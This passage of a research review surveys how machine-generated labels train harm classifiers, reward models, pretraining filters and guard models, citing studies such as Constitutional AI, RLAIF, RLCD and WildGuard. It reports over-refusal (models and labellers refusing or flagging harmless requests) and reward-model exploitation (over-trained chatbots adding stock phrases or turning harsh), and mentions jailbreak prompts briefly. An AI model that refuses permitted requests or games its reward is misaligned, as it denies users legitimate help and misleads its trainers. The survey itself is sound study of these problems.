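BERT already had enough gold labels at level A, and the pseudo-labels made almost no difference. It gained four to five points at levels B and C, which had fewer gold labels. Rosenthal and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that democratic co-training helps most when the starting classifier is weak. FastText fits that pattern at level B. Trained on OLID alone, it scored no better than giving every tweet the most common label. It could also learn from the stronger models in the ensemble, since their scores went into the average.

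FastText's drop at level C is an apparent exception, measured on only 213 tweets. On a larger test set drawn from the same stream as SOLID, FastText rose from 0.387 to 0.504 at level C. BERT gained only 1.8 points at level C but nearly 11 at level B. The benefit at level B is therefore well supported, but its size at level C is uncertain.

The larger test set also separates easy tweets, on which the four models agreed with high confidence, from hard ones, on which they agreed with less confidence. The researchers compared BERT with a simple rule that marks a tweet as offensive if it contains any of 22 curse words.

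| Macro F1 at level A | Easy tweets | Hard tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, OLID only | 0.983 | 0.557 |
| BERT, with SOLID | 0.983 | 0.570 |
| 22 curse words | 0.936 | 0.580 |

Even with the pseudo-labels, BERT did slightly worse than the word list on the hard tweets. One of these insulted a whole country without swearing, and another used "sucks" to describe loneliness. The confidence filter had removed most such tweets from the training data, so the pseudo-labels mainly covered tweets that were already easy to classify. The scores on easy tweets are also somewhat inflated, because the four models labelled 2,500 of the harmless ones and nobody checked those labels.

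### Keeping the most confident labels

The choice of filter can affect what the student learns. Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) compared two common filters in *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, using about 31,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each comment had a hatefulness score from −8 to 6, and any score above zero counted as hate speech.

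Ludwig and colleagues first measured how much pseudo-labels could add. Trained on 200 gold-labelled texts, half of them hateful, a multilingual language model reached an F1 of 0.67. An extra training stage that moves texts of the same class closer together raised this to 0.69. With the full set of more than 31,000 labels, the model reached 0.76 in ordinary training and 0.72 with the extra stage. About 150 times as many labels thus raised the best score by only seven points, which is roughly the most that pseudo-labels could be expected to add. Besides the 200 training labels, they used a separate human-labelled set to choose the best version of each model and correct its confidence.

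The 0.69 model then served as the teacher. The threshold rule kept every pseudo-label with a confidence of at least 0.80. The ratio rule kept the most confident 10% of each predicted class. If the teacher labelled 700 of 1,000 comments as normal and 300 as hateful, the ratio rule would keep 70 normal and 30 hateful comments.

The teacher was biased towards "normal", even though its training data was balanced. It predicted that class more often, and its "normal" labels were more confident and more accurate than its "hateful" ones. The bias was strongest among the high-confidence labels, which are the ones a threshold selects.

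Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, had found the same effect in images. They trained FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that uses pseudo-labels and also compares altered versions of each image, on equal numbers of images from ten classes. Its pseudo-labels were still unbalanced, largely because some classes resemble others. For example, it labelled many ships as planes. A student trained on such pseudo-labels inherits the imbalance and reinforces it. Raising the confidence threshold does not reliably fix this, because with another image model it could make the imbalance worse.

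A teacher trained on 100 examples may similarly label an unfamiliar hateful comment as normal, because hateful comments share most of their vocabulary with ordinary ones and so few examples cannot cover the many forms of hate speech.

Wang and colleagues correct for the bias by lowering the score of any class that the model has recently predicted often. This improved results on images, but when detecting harmful text, a strong push towards equal classes could cause many false alarms, because over 99% of a random sample of tweets may be harmless.

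Ludwig and colleagues applied both rules to sets of 1,000 unlabelled comments. In one series they varied the share of hateful comments, and in another they kept that share at 30% and varied how toxic the hateful comments were.

| Change in the unlabelled comments | Threshold of 0.80 | Top 10% of each predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hate rises from 10% to 90% | F1 is steady up to 50%, then falls, in places below the model with 200 labels | F1 is best near 50% and falls on both sides |
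| Hateful comments become more toxic | F1 falls | F1 rises but stays below the threshold rule |

The teacher's bias explains much of the first row. When most comments are normal, many of the teacher's predictions are both confident and correct, so the threshold rule keeps plenty of accurate labels. As the share of hate rises, the rule keeps fewer labels and more of them are wrong. Until hate reaches about 50% of the comments, the better class balance makes up for this. The ratio rule always keeps about 100 labels, so its results depend mainly on how balanced those labels are.

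The second row casts doubt on the assumption that confidence tracks correctness. The teacher mislabelled fewer of the more toxic comments as normal, but it did not give more of them a high-confidence "hateful" label, so the threshold rule did not pick up more hate. The rule also kept fewer labels overall as toxicity rose, which Ludwig and colleagues give as the reason for its falling F1.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend the threshold rule when labelled and unlabelled text come from the same domain, for instance when the hate targets the same groups, because the teacher will then make many confident predictions. They suggest the ratio rule for a new domain. A histogram of the teacher's confidences can help with the choice, since many confident predictions favour the threshold rule. They also advise adding text from existing hate speech datasets to the unlabelled pool, because randomly collected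 posts contain little hate.

The advice on new domains goes beyond the experiment, in which all the unlabelled comments came from the same collection as the labelled ones. The lowest share of hate in the experiment, 10%, is also far above the rate in ordinary tweets. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.6%, the labeller flagged 5,540 tweets, but only 570 were harmful. The ratio rule would keep the 554 flagged tweets with the highest confidence scores. Nearly all of these could be harmful, or most could be harmless, depending on how well the labeller ranks the tweets it flags.

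### Pseudo-labels across languages

Most hate speech datasets are in English, so researchers have also used self-training to transfer labels to languages that have none. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection with Pseudo-Label Fine-Tuning*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2022) trained a multilingual model on English gold labels and used it to label text in another language. They then fine-tuned a second model, pre-trained on that language alone, on the pseudo-labels. Across six languages in three scripts, this improved macro F1 by an average of 7.6% over earlier methods that used no labels in the target language.

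Transfer between languages can also fail badly. In *Label modification and bootstrapping for zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection*, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023) trained three models on English posts from a white-nationalist forum and had them label 3,337 German tweets by majority vote. The tweets also had human labels, so the models' labels could be checked.

| | Pseudo-label: harmless | Pseudo-label: hateful |
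|---|---|---|
| Gold label: harmless | 2,688 | 42 |
| Gold label: hateful | 573 | 34 |

The vote missed 573 of the 607 hateful tweets. About 82% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but labelling every tweet harmless would have been slightly more accurate. When the three models continued training on these labels, one stopped predicting hate, and the other two gained less than one point of macro F1. The model that stopped predicting hate had already trained poorly on the English posts, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues also suspect that training a model on labels it helped to produce amplifies its existing bias. Zia and colleagues instead used the labels to train a different model, which had already learned the target language. This may partly explain their better result, although the two studies also used different teachers and datasets.

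Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, examined models trained on English and traced their failures in Italian and Spanish to taboo exclamations that are not hateful in those languages. A teacher model that labels these exclamations as hateful would pass the systematic error on to its student.

Collecting a few gold labels in the target language may be a better use of effort. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) found that a small number gave strong results and that the benefit of each further label shrank quickly.

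### Checking only the disputed labels

People can also correct pseudo-labels before a student learns from them. Lovitt, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning*, tried this on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. They had 500 gold-labelled posts and 1,500 unlabelled ones. The gold labels had four levels: no explicit mention of suicide, suicidal thoughts without a plan, a plan or self-harm, and a past attempt. Only 41 of the labelled posts described an attempt.

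A plain confidence threshold failed here because nearly all the pseudo-labels that passed it belonged to the largest class, and the imbalance grew with each round. Lovitt and colleagues switched to a version of the ratio rule, which added the most confident 25% of each predicted class in every round until fewer than 200 posts remained. A final classifier labelled the rest. They ran the whole procedure five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the gold labels, and took a majority vote.

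The five runs agreed on 1,056 posts and disagreed on 444. Two annotators checked the 444, found that the majority label was right for 287 (64.6%), and corrected the others.

| Training data | Macro F1 | F1 for past attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gold labels | 0.599 | 0.467 |
| With 1,500 unchecked pseudo-labels | 0.701 | 0.589 |
| With the disputed pseudo-labels corrected | 0.745 | 0.720 |

The unchecked pseudo-labels produced most of the overall gain, but for past attempts the corrections added slightly more than the pseudo-labels. Past attempts made up 7.0% of the disputed posts and 4.6% of the undisputed ones, so checking the disputed posts directed more human effort to the rarest class.

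The comparison probably overstates the gain. Lovitt and colleagues tested each model on gold-labelled posts held out of its training. But each of those posts had been used in four of the five training runs that produced the pseudo-labels, so information about the test posts could reach the model through those labels. On a separate official test of 100 posts, the final model reached an F1 of 0.746, weighted by class size, and placed fourth among 21 teams. Lovitt and colleagues give no score on that test for a model trained on the 500 gold labels alone.

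After the corrections, people had judged 944 of the 2,000 training posts, so a fair comparison would include a model trained on 944 gold labels and no pseudo-labels. The study did not test one. Nobody checked the other 1,056 posts, on which the runs agreed. Any two runs shared about three-quarters of their gold training data, so they could easily make the same mistake, and checking only disputed labels would miss it.

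## Training the model itself on machine judgements, from 2022

The reward models that guide a chatbot's reinforcement learning usually learn from people's choices between two responses. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. For harmlessness labels, people have to provoke the model into writing something harmful and then read the result. Since 2022, developers have used language models for much of this judging. They have also used models to score text for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web.

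### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. They relied on short written principles, 16 for each of two stages. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

They started from a model that had learned only to be helpful, through RLHF, and that would therefore often assist with harmful requests. The first stage works as follows:

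1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful text. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on a randomly drawn principle asks the model what is harmful about its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the plan and gives the reasons.
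4. Critique and revision repeat until there are four revisions, each with a newly drawn principle.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions by ordinary supervised training. The training set also includes the helpful model's answers to harmless prompts, so that the new model stays useful.

The stage used 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had generated the rest.

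Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. They improved the revisions of small models, but large models revised almost as well without critiques. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

### A choice between two responses as a soft label

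In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the prompt, both responses and a principle as a multiple-choice question. The developers read off the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)", so it doesn't need to write out an answer. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, with the remainder spread over other words, dividing each by their sum gives a soft preference label of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

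The reward model gives the two responses scores *s*_A and *s*_B. In the usual form of such a model, the predicted probability that A is better is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Training moves this prediction towards the label. The prediction matches a label of 0.75 when the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 0.75 were rounded up to a hard label of 1, no finite difference would match it, so training would keep pushing the scores apart even if the feedback model had been unsure.

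Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: answers it gave a probability of 75% were right about 75% of the time. The probabilities were no longer well calibrated when Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The written reasoning usually committed it to one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. This caps the target difference in scores at ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Soft pseudo-labels slow down confirmation bias in classifiers for a similar reason.

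The reward model learned from 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also supplied the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and the 42,496 hand-written harmful prompts. *Constitutional AI* therefore replaced only the human judgements of which response is less harmful.

Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to score well on this reward model. Over-trained models became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to harmful prompts. They presumably learned to add these phrases because the reward model gave them high scores.

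### AI feedback against human feedback

Bai and colleagues compared their models by having crowdworkers chat with two at a time and choose the better response at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness.

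The models differed in more than the source of their labels, because the human labels often rewarded evasive responses, which the new evaluation penalised. Those labels came from an earlier project that had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response. Workers had often chosen evasions such as "I can't answer that", which probably made the model trained on their choices evasive. In the new evaluation, workers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion. The mismatch does illustrate a practical advantage of AI feedback, since developers who change their minds about what they want can rewrite a few principles instead of collecting new labels.

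Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and machine labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took prompts and response pairs from existing collections of human preferences, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large language model. The rest of the procedure was the same for both. The chatbots trained with these reward models were the smallest version of PaLM 2.

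Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and this bias is stronger in small ones. Lee and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. Human evaluators then rated single responses as harmless or harmful, and ranked responses for the other two tasks.

| Training | Harmless responses | Preferred to supervised model, helpful dialogue | Preferred to supervised model, summaries |
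|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 64% | – | – |
| Human feedback | 76% | 64% | 73% |
| AI feedback | 88% | 63% | 71% |

Models trained on AI feedback did as well as models trained on human feedback on helpfulness and summaries, and 12% of their responses were harmful, compared with 24% for human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

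The harmlessness result has two weaknesses. The human labels came from the same Anthropic project that had rewarded evasion, so new labels collected under better instructions might have given better results. Evaluators also judged only harmlessness, and as Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. The 88% rate therefore doesn't measure how many responses were needless refusals.

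PaLM 2 Large was also much bigger than the model trained on its labels. When the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, evaluators still preferred the result to the supervised model for 68% of summaries. In another variant, the labeller rated each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model, and the figure rose to 74%. Neither variant was tested for harmlessness, so these results don't show that a model can make itself safer with its own labels.

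A later review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. That is, people make more random errors, while models make more systematic errors, which adding more labels does not correct.

### Labels from two opposed prompts

Small models can be very poor judges of harm. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, reproduced Anthropic's second stage with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B as the labeller. The resulting reward model agreed with human harmlessness labels on only 35.6% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the labels must have contained systematic errors.

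Part of the difficulty is that both responses come from the same prompt and are often about equally good or bad. In one example, both responses helped a user make a damaging claim about someone, but the labeller still scored one at 0.577 and the other at 0.422.

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) avoids the judging step. The developer makes two versions of each prompt that differ only in a short description of the assistant, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. The model answers both, and the answer to the "harmless" version is automatically labelled "better". For the user with the damaging claim, one answer warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while the other encouraged the user to go ahead. The two versions should be worded as similarly as possible, because the reward model could otherwise learn an unrelated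 difference between the answers, such as length or style.

A confidence threshold in self-training involves a similar tradeoff. Both methods discard the borderline cases, which would be the most informative if their labels were right, and keep the clear ones, whose labels are more accurate.

| Model that produced the training pairs | Agreement with human labels, AI feedback | Agreement with human labels, RLCD | GPT-4 finds RLCD's chatbot more harmless |
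|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 52.4% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 55.9% | 60.3% |

Human evaluators also favoured RLCD, with average scores of 5.62 to 3.38 for LLaMA-7B and 4.71 to 4.29 for LLaMA-30B. Yang and colleagues then kept RLCD's answer pairs but had the model label them by comparing the answers. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on RLCD's original, automatic labels 86% of the time, so the small model was better at producing contrasting answers on request than at recognising the contrast afterwards. With LLaMA-30B, the preference fell to 54.6%, so this advantage had almost disappeared.

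Even RLCD agreed with human labels only 52% to 56% of the time, which is not far above chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in the human labels may explain some of the disagreement, since AI feedback from LLaMA-30B reduced harmful output reasonably well even though its reward model agreed with people less than half the time. They did not train a chatbot on human labels, so it is unknown how RLCD compares with full supervision. An automatic label is also wrong whenever the model ignores the description in the prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore has the model score the two answers as well, which brings back some of the judging that RLCD removed.

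### Newer labellers and needless refusals

AI feedback has since been used for more than comparing pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its use for testing models and for grading answers against written rubrics during training. Even with more capable labellers, it is still unclear whether AI labels are as good as human ones. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's labels for HH-RLHF had a win rate of 49.2%, against 55.7% for one trained on the human labels. On summaries, the two rates were close, at 59.2% and 60.2%. These results do not necessarily contradict the result from Google, because a win rate measures which response a judge prefers, and a response can be harmless without being preferred.

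*RLTHF* got its best results by combining human labels with GPT-4o's. People labelled a selected 6% or 7% of the pairs, and a reward model refined on these labels then relabelled the whole dataset. The resulting model beat both the one trained on GPT-4o's labels and the one trained entirely on human labels. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs did not achieve this. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from combining human and machine feedback, so the choice of pairs for people to label may matter more than the combination itself. Lovitt and colleagues had likewise found human checks of suicide-risk posts most useful when directed at disputed labels.

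Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several ways of labelling preferences, though not specifically for harm, against an existing gold set. People working without language models matched the gold label on 81% of pairs with a clear answer and 76% of subjective pairs. Language models guided by human labels on similar examples matched it on 93% and 84%.

For safety training, a wrong label can teach a model to help with harm, but it can also teach over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labeller whose mistakes can be traced. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, records ten attributes, such as the topic of the prompt, whether it asks for a specific method, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed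 rules turn these into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is better:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

Suppose a student asks why a certain poison is dangerous, and the chatbot produces one informative answer and one refusal. If Llama correctly records a sensitive topic, a learning purpose and no request for a method, the answer counts as helpful compliance and ranks at the top, above the unjustified refusal. If Llama gets only the last attribute wrong and records a request for a method, the answer counts as harmful compliance and falls to the bottom, while the refusal counts as justified, so the chatbot learns to refuse such questions.

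Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs labelled in this way. Its refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic prompts. In a control run, Llama interpreted the prompt separately for each response, so its interpretation could differ within a pair. The refusal rate on harmless prompts was then three points higher. These differences are small, and the model still refused many harmless prompts. When Lyu and Rahmani tested the labeller on 200 prompts, it failed to produce usable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Such failures yield no training labels, so self-harm, a topic where safety matters greatly, could be under-represented in the training data.

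Other developers reward models for avoiding needless refusals. For harmless prompts, the training reward in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) is the average of two machine scores. One comes from a reward model that favours helpful answers, and the other from GPT-5-mini, which grades refusals from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also blocks safe related requests). According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI moved from teaching o3 when to refuse to focusing GPT-5 Thinking's safety training on whether the output was safe.

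### Scoring the text before the model learns from it

All of these methods correct a model that has already learned from harmful text. Developers can also apply machine labels earlier, to the pretraining text, which is far too large for people to label.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence in 1.95 million documents with Detoxify, a classifier trained on human-labelled online comments. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on whether its score passed a threshold, and trained a model on the marked text. This method, called conditional training, lets the model learn from toxic sentences while also learning which marker goes with them. To get harmless text, the user begins the prompt with the "good" marker.

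After conditional training, the average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and general language ability changed little. Discarding the worst documents was the next best approach overall, but on two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a code style, it reduced the model's ability more than any other method did.

Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the markers partway through pretraining. Models pretrained normally on the first half of the text, with markers only in the second half, stayed more toxic than the one that had seen markers from the start. Models that saw markers only in the last tenth were more toxic still. The markers did not make the model safe against deliberate attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds.

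The size of the improvement is uncertain because Detoxify scored both the training text and the model's output. If Detoxify missed insults without swear words, for instance, the model could learn to produce them under the "good" marker, and the test would count them as harmless. The models were also very small, with 124 million parameters.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models and automated almost every step. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The language model Qwen 2.5-7B and a small classifier trained on such ratings then each scored the remaining pages. They used the higher of the two scores for each page, which favours recall over precision.

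Some candidate labellers marked far too many safe pages as unsafe. Llama 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because of "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A small version of Qwen gave Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for illegal activity. Maini and colleagues rejected these labellers, but the combination they chose also marked many safe pages as unsafe. Such mistakes do less damage here than in a system that deletes text, because Maini and colleagues rewrote the pages instead. They had Llama 3.1-8B rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain the sensitive parts. They turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles on ethics based on those dialogues. They also inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe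 text.

Each model then had ordinary safety training, after which nearly all attacks failed regardless of how the model had been pretrained. The differences appeared after the models were trained further on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
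| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With warning markers added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. The gains came from text that discussed harm in a safe context, and from the markers. When Maini and colleagues used the markers only in later training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used early in training.

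The effect on harmless requests is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics found no increase. GPT-4o-mini judged those responses, and its ratings were also the reference for choosing the classifiers, so the study depends heavily on one model's judgements of safety. The study does not include a comparison with human-scored pretraining text, though it would hardly be practical for people to score the 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that the classifiers scored. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that adding synthetic documents to pretraining improved later behaviour, with only a marginal effect on general ability.

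### Filtering single tokens

A score for a whole page is imprecise when only a sentence or two is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill, such as making biological weapons, while leaving related harmless knowledge intact. The models they could train were too small to show such skills, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology.

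Nobody has a large set of human labels for single tokens, so Rathi and Radford derived weak ones from the inner workings of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The labels came about in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the description was medical. After the removal of features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
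2. A token became "medical" if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average. Requiring two features reduced the errors from any single badly described one.
3. A neighbouring token also became "medical" if at least one of the features responded to it at all. This extended the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".
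4. The third step repeated until no more tokens changed.

Running Gemma over an entire pretraining set would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical. The classifier is a linear model that uses the internal activations of two small language models, one trained to read text forwards and the other backwards. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" may concern medicine or computers, depending on what comes before and after it. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. The test labels came from the same features as the training labels, so these scores measure agreement with the weak labels rather than with human judgement.

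The classifier then marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text. The model either read these tokens without learning to predict them or saw a blank marker in their place. With blank markers, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training on unfiltered text with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and lost only a little ability in biology. The effect of token filtering grew with model size over the range Rathi and Radford tested.

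### How much label noise a filter tolerates

To measure the effect of mistakes, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. If *a* is its accuracy and *r* the share of labels flipped, a label is correct either because it was right and stayed the same or because it was wrong and flipped. The error rate is therefore

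1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *a*)*r*

With *a* = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%. Even small increases like this made the filter much less effective, although further noise mattered less once the error rate was high.

This sensitivity is consistent with the earlier result that a classifier can learn well from labels with random errors. A classifier in training can average over many labels, but a filter acts on each label once. Every mislabelled medical token therefore goes into the training text, where the model can learn from it.

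A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers its threshold so that it removes nearly all medical tokens, along with many others. Larger models can then learn most other subjects from the remaining text, but this takes more computing power, and the models did somewhat worse on every subject.

Noise in the classifier's training labels did less harm. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document containing it. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse than the original. In another test, a 13-million-parameter model supplied the training labels for the 224-million-parameter one. The larger model was better than the smaller one at labelling tokens but worse at labelling documents.

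In Maini and colleagues' experiments, filtering made later safety training harder. Rathi and Radford tested whether this was true of their models by training them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanks refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds of question at similar rates.

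Their explanation is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a harmful way, so a model that has never seen such text lacks a similar cue. Unfamiliar words are also too coarse a cue for separating topics within medicine. Models trained on filtered text could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out several dangerous subjects might therefore find it hard to train the model to respond differently to each.

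## Guard models trained on machine-made labels, from 2023

Many developers supplement a chatbot's own safety training with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens users' prompts, the chatbot's responses, or both. In 2023, people still labelled the training examples for a leading guard model. Within two years, language models were writing much of the training text and supplying many of the labels.

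### Labels from an in-house red team

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had people label every example. They took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had one of Meta's language models answer them, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team, staff who normally probe models for weaknesses, marked each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and named the kind of harm. The red team also discarded badly formatted examples, but Inan and colleagues describe no separate audit of the labels.

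The set holds 13,997 prompts with responses. Three-quarters of them were used to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the rest served as a test. The trained model's F1 on that test was 87.2% for prompts and 88.4% for responses, compared with 81.6% and 80.1% for GPT-4, which was not trained on the data. Only 89 prompts in the full set concerned suicide or self-harm and 166 concerned guns or illegal weapons, so the test probably contained about 22 of the former and 42 of the latter.

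Inan and colleagues used a simple rule to produce some extra labels for Llama Guard, which receives the safety policy along with the text it has to classify. For some unsafe examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". The new label is correct because the policy no longer covers the violation, and it teaches the model to apply the policy it is given rather than a memorised one.

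### Synthetic prompts and GPT-4's labels

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used language models for most of the writing and labelling. Of its 86,759 training items, 87% are synthetic. Models wrote harmful prompts in 13 categories, and GPT-4 wrote harmless ones that resemble them. A rewriting tool then turned many prompts of both kinds into jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Several chatbots answered under instructions either to comply or to refuse. The other 13% consists of 9,491 prompts from annotator-written datasets and 1,888 from real conversations with chatbots.

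To check the chatbots' answers, GPT-4 labelled whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. If a label did not match what the chatbot's instructions had called for, the researchers moved the item to another category. They also had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of the labels for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

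For testing, three annotators labelled each of 1,725 new exchanges. Their agreement was only moderate for harm. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses, compared with 0.72 for refusals. On this test, WildGuard roughly matched the model that had labelled much of its training data:

| F1 on WildGuard's test | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals |
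|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9% | 75.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 | 87.9% | 77.3% | 92.4% |

The results in both rows may be somewhat inflated because the test prompts came from the same synthetic pipeline as the training prompts. The researchers also used GPT-4 to decide which human labels to recheck, so mistakes that GPT-4 shared with the annotators stayed in the test. Lovitt and colleagues' check of disputed suicide-risk labels had the same limitation.

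### Human votes on conversations, model votes on responses

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, used human labels where possible and machine labels where the human ones were unsuitable. Their 34,248 samples start from prompts in existing collections. An early Mistral model, which often complied with harmful requests, wrote most of the responses, and Google's Gemma 2 wrote 5,200 refusals. Twelve annotators labelled everything except those refusals. Each item they labelled received at least three judgements, and agreement was about 74%. Supervisors audited 10% to 15% of each batch.

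To keep the work manageable, annotators gave each conversation a single label. A safe label applied to both the prompt and the response. An unsafe label applied only to the prompt, because the response might have been a refusal. A jury of three language models then decided by majority vote whether each response in the unsafe conversations was harmful.

A guard model trained with the jury's labels reached an F1 of 75.3% on the responses in WildGuard's test. When Ghosh and colleagues instead gave each response its conversation's human label, F1 fell to 51.1%. The human annotators were not careless, but they had labeled conversations, and training the guard model required labels for individual responses.

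Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury without using human labels. They picked the combination of models and instructions whose votes correlated best with WildGuard's on 2,000 samples, and left out a fourth model because its votes largely duplicated those of two others. The jury may therefore have inherited some of WildGuard's mistakes, which may themselves come from GPT-4.

Several human-labelled tests can be used to compare the three guard models. The version of XSTest used here pairs hand-written prompts with responses, and many of the prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

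| | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of prompts | people | language models | existing collections |
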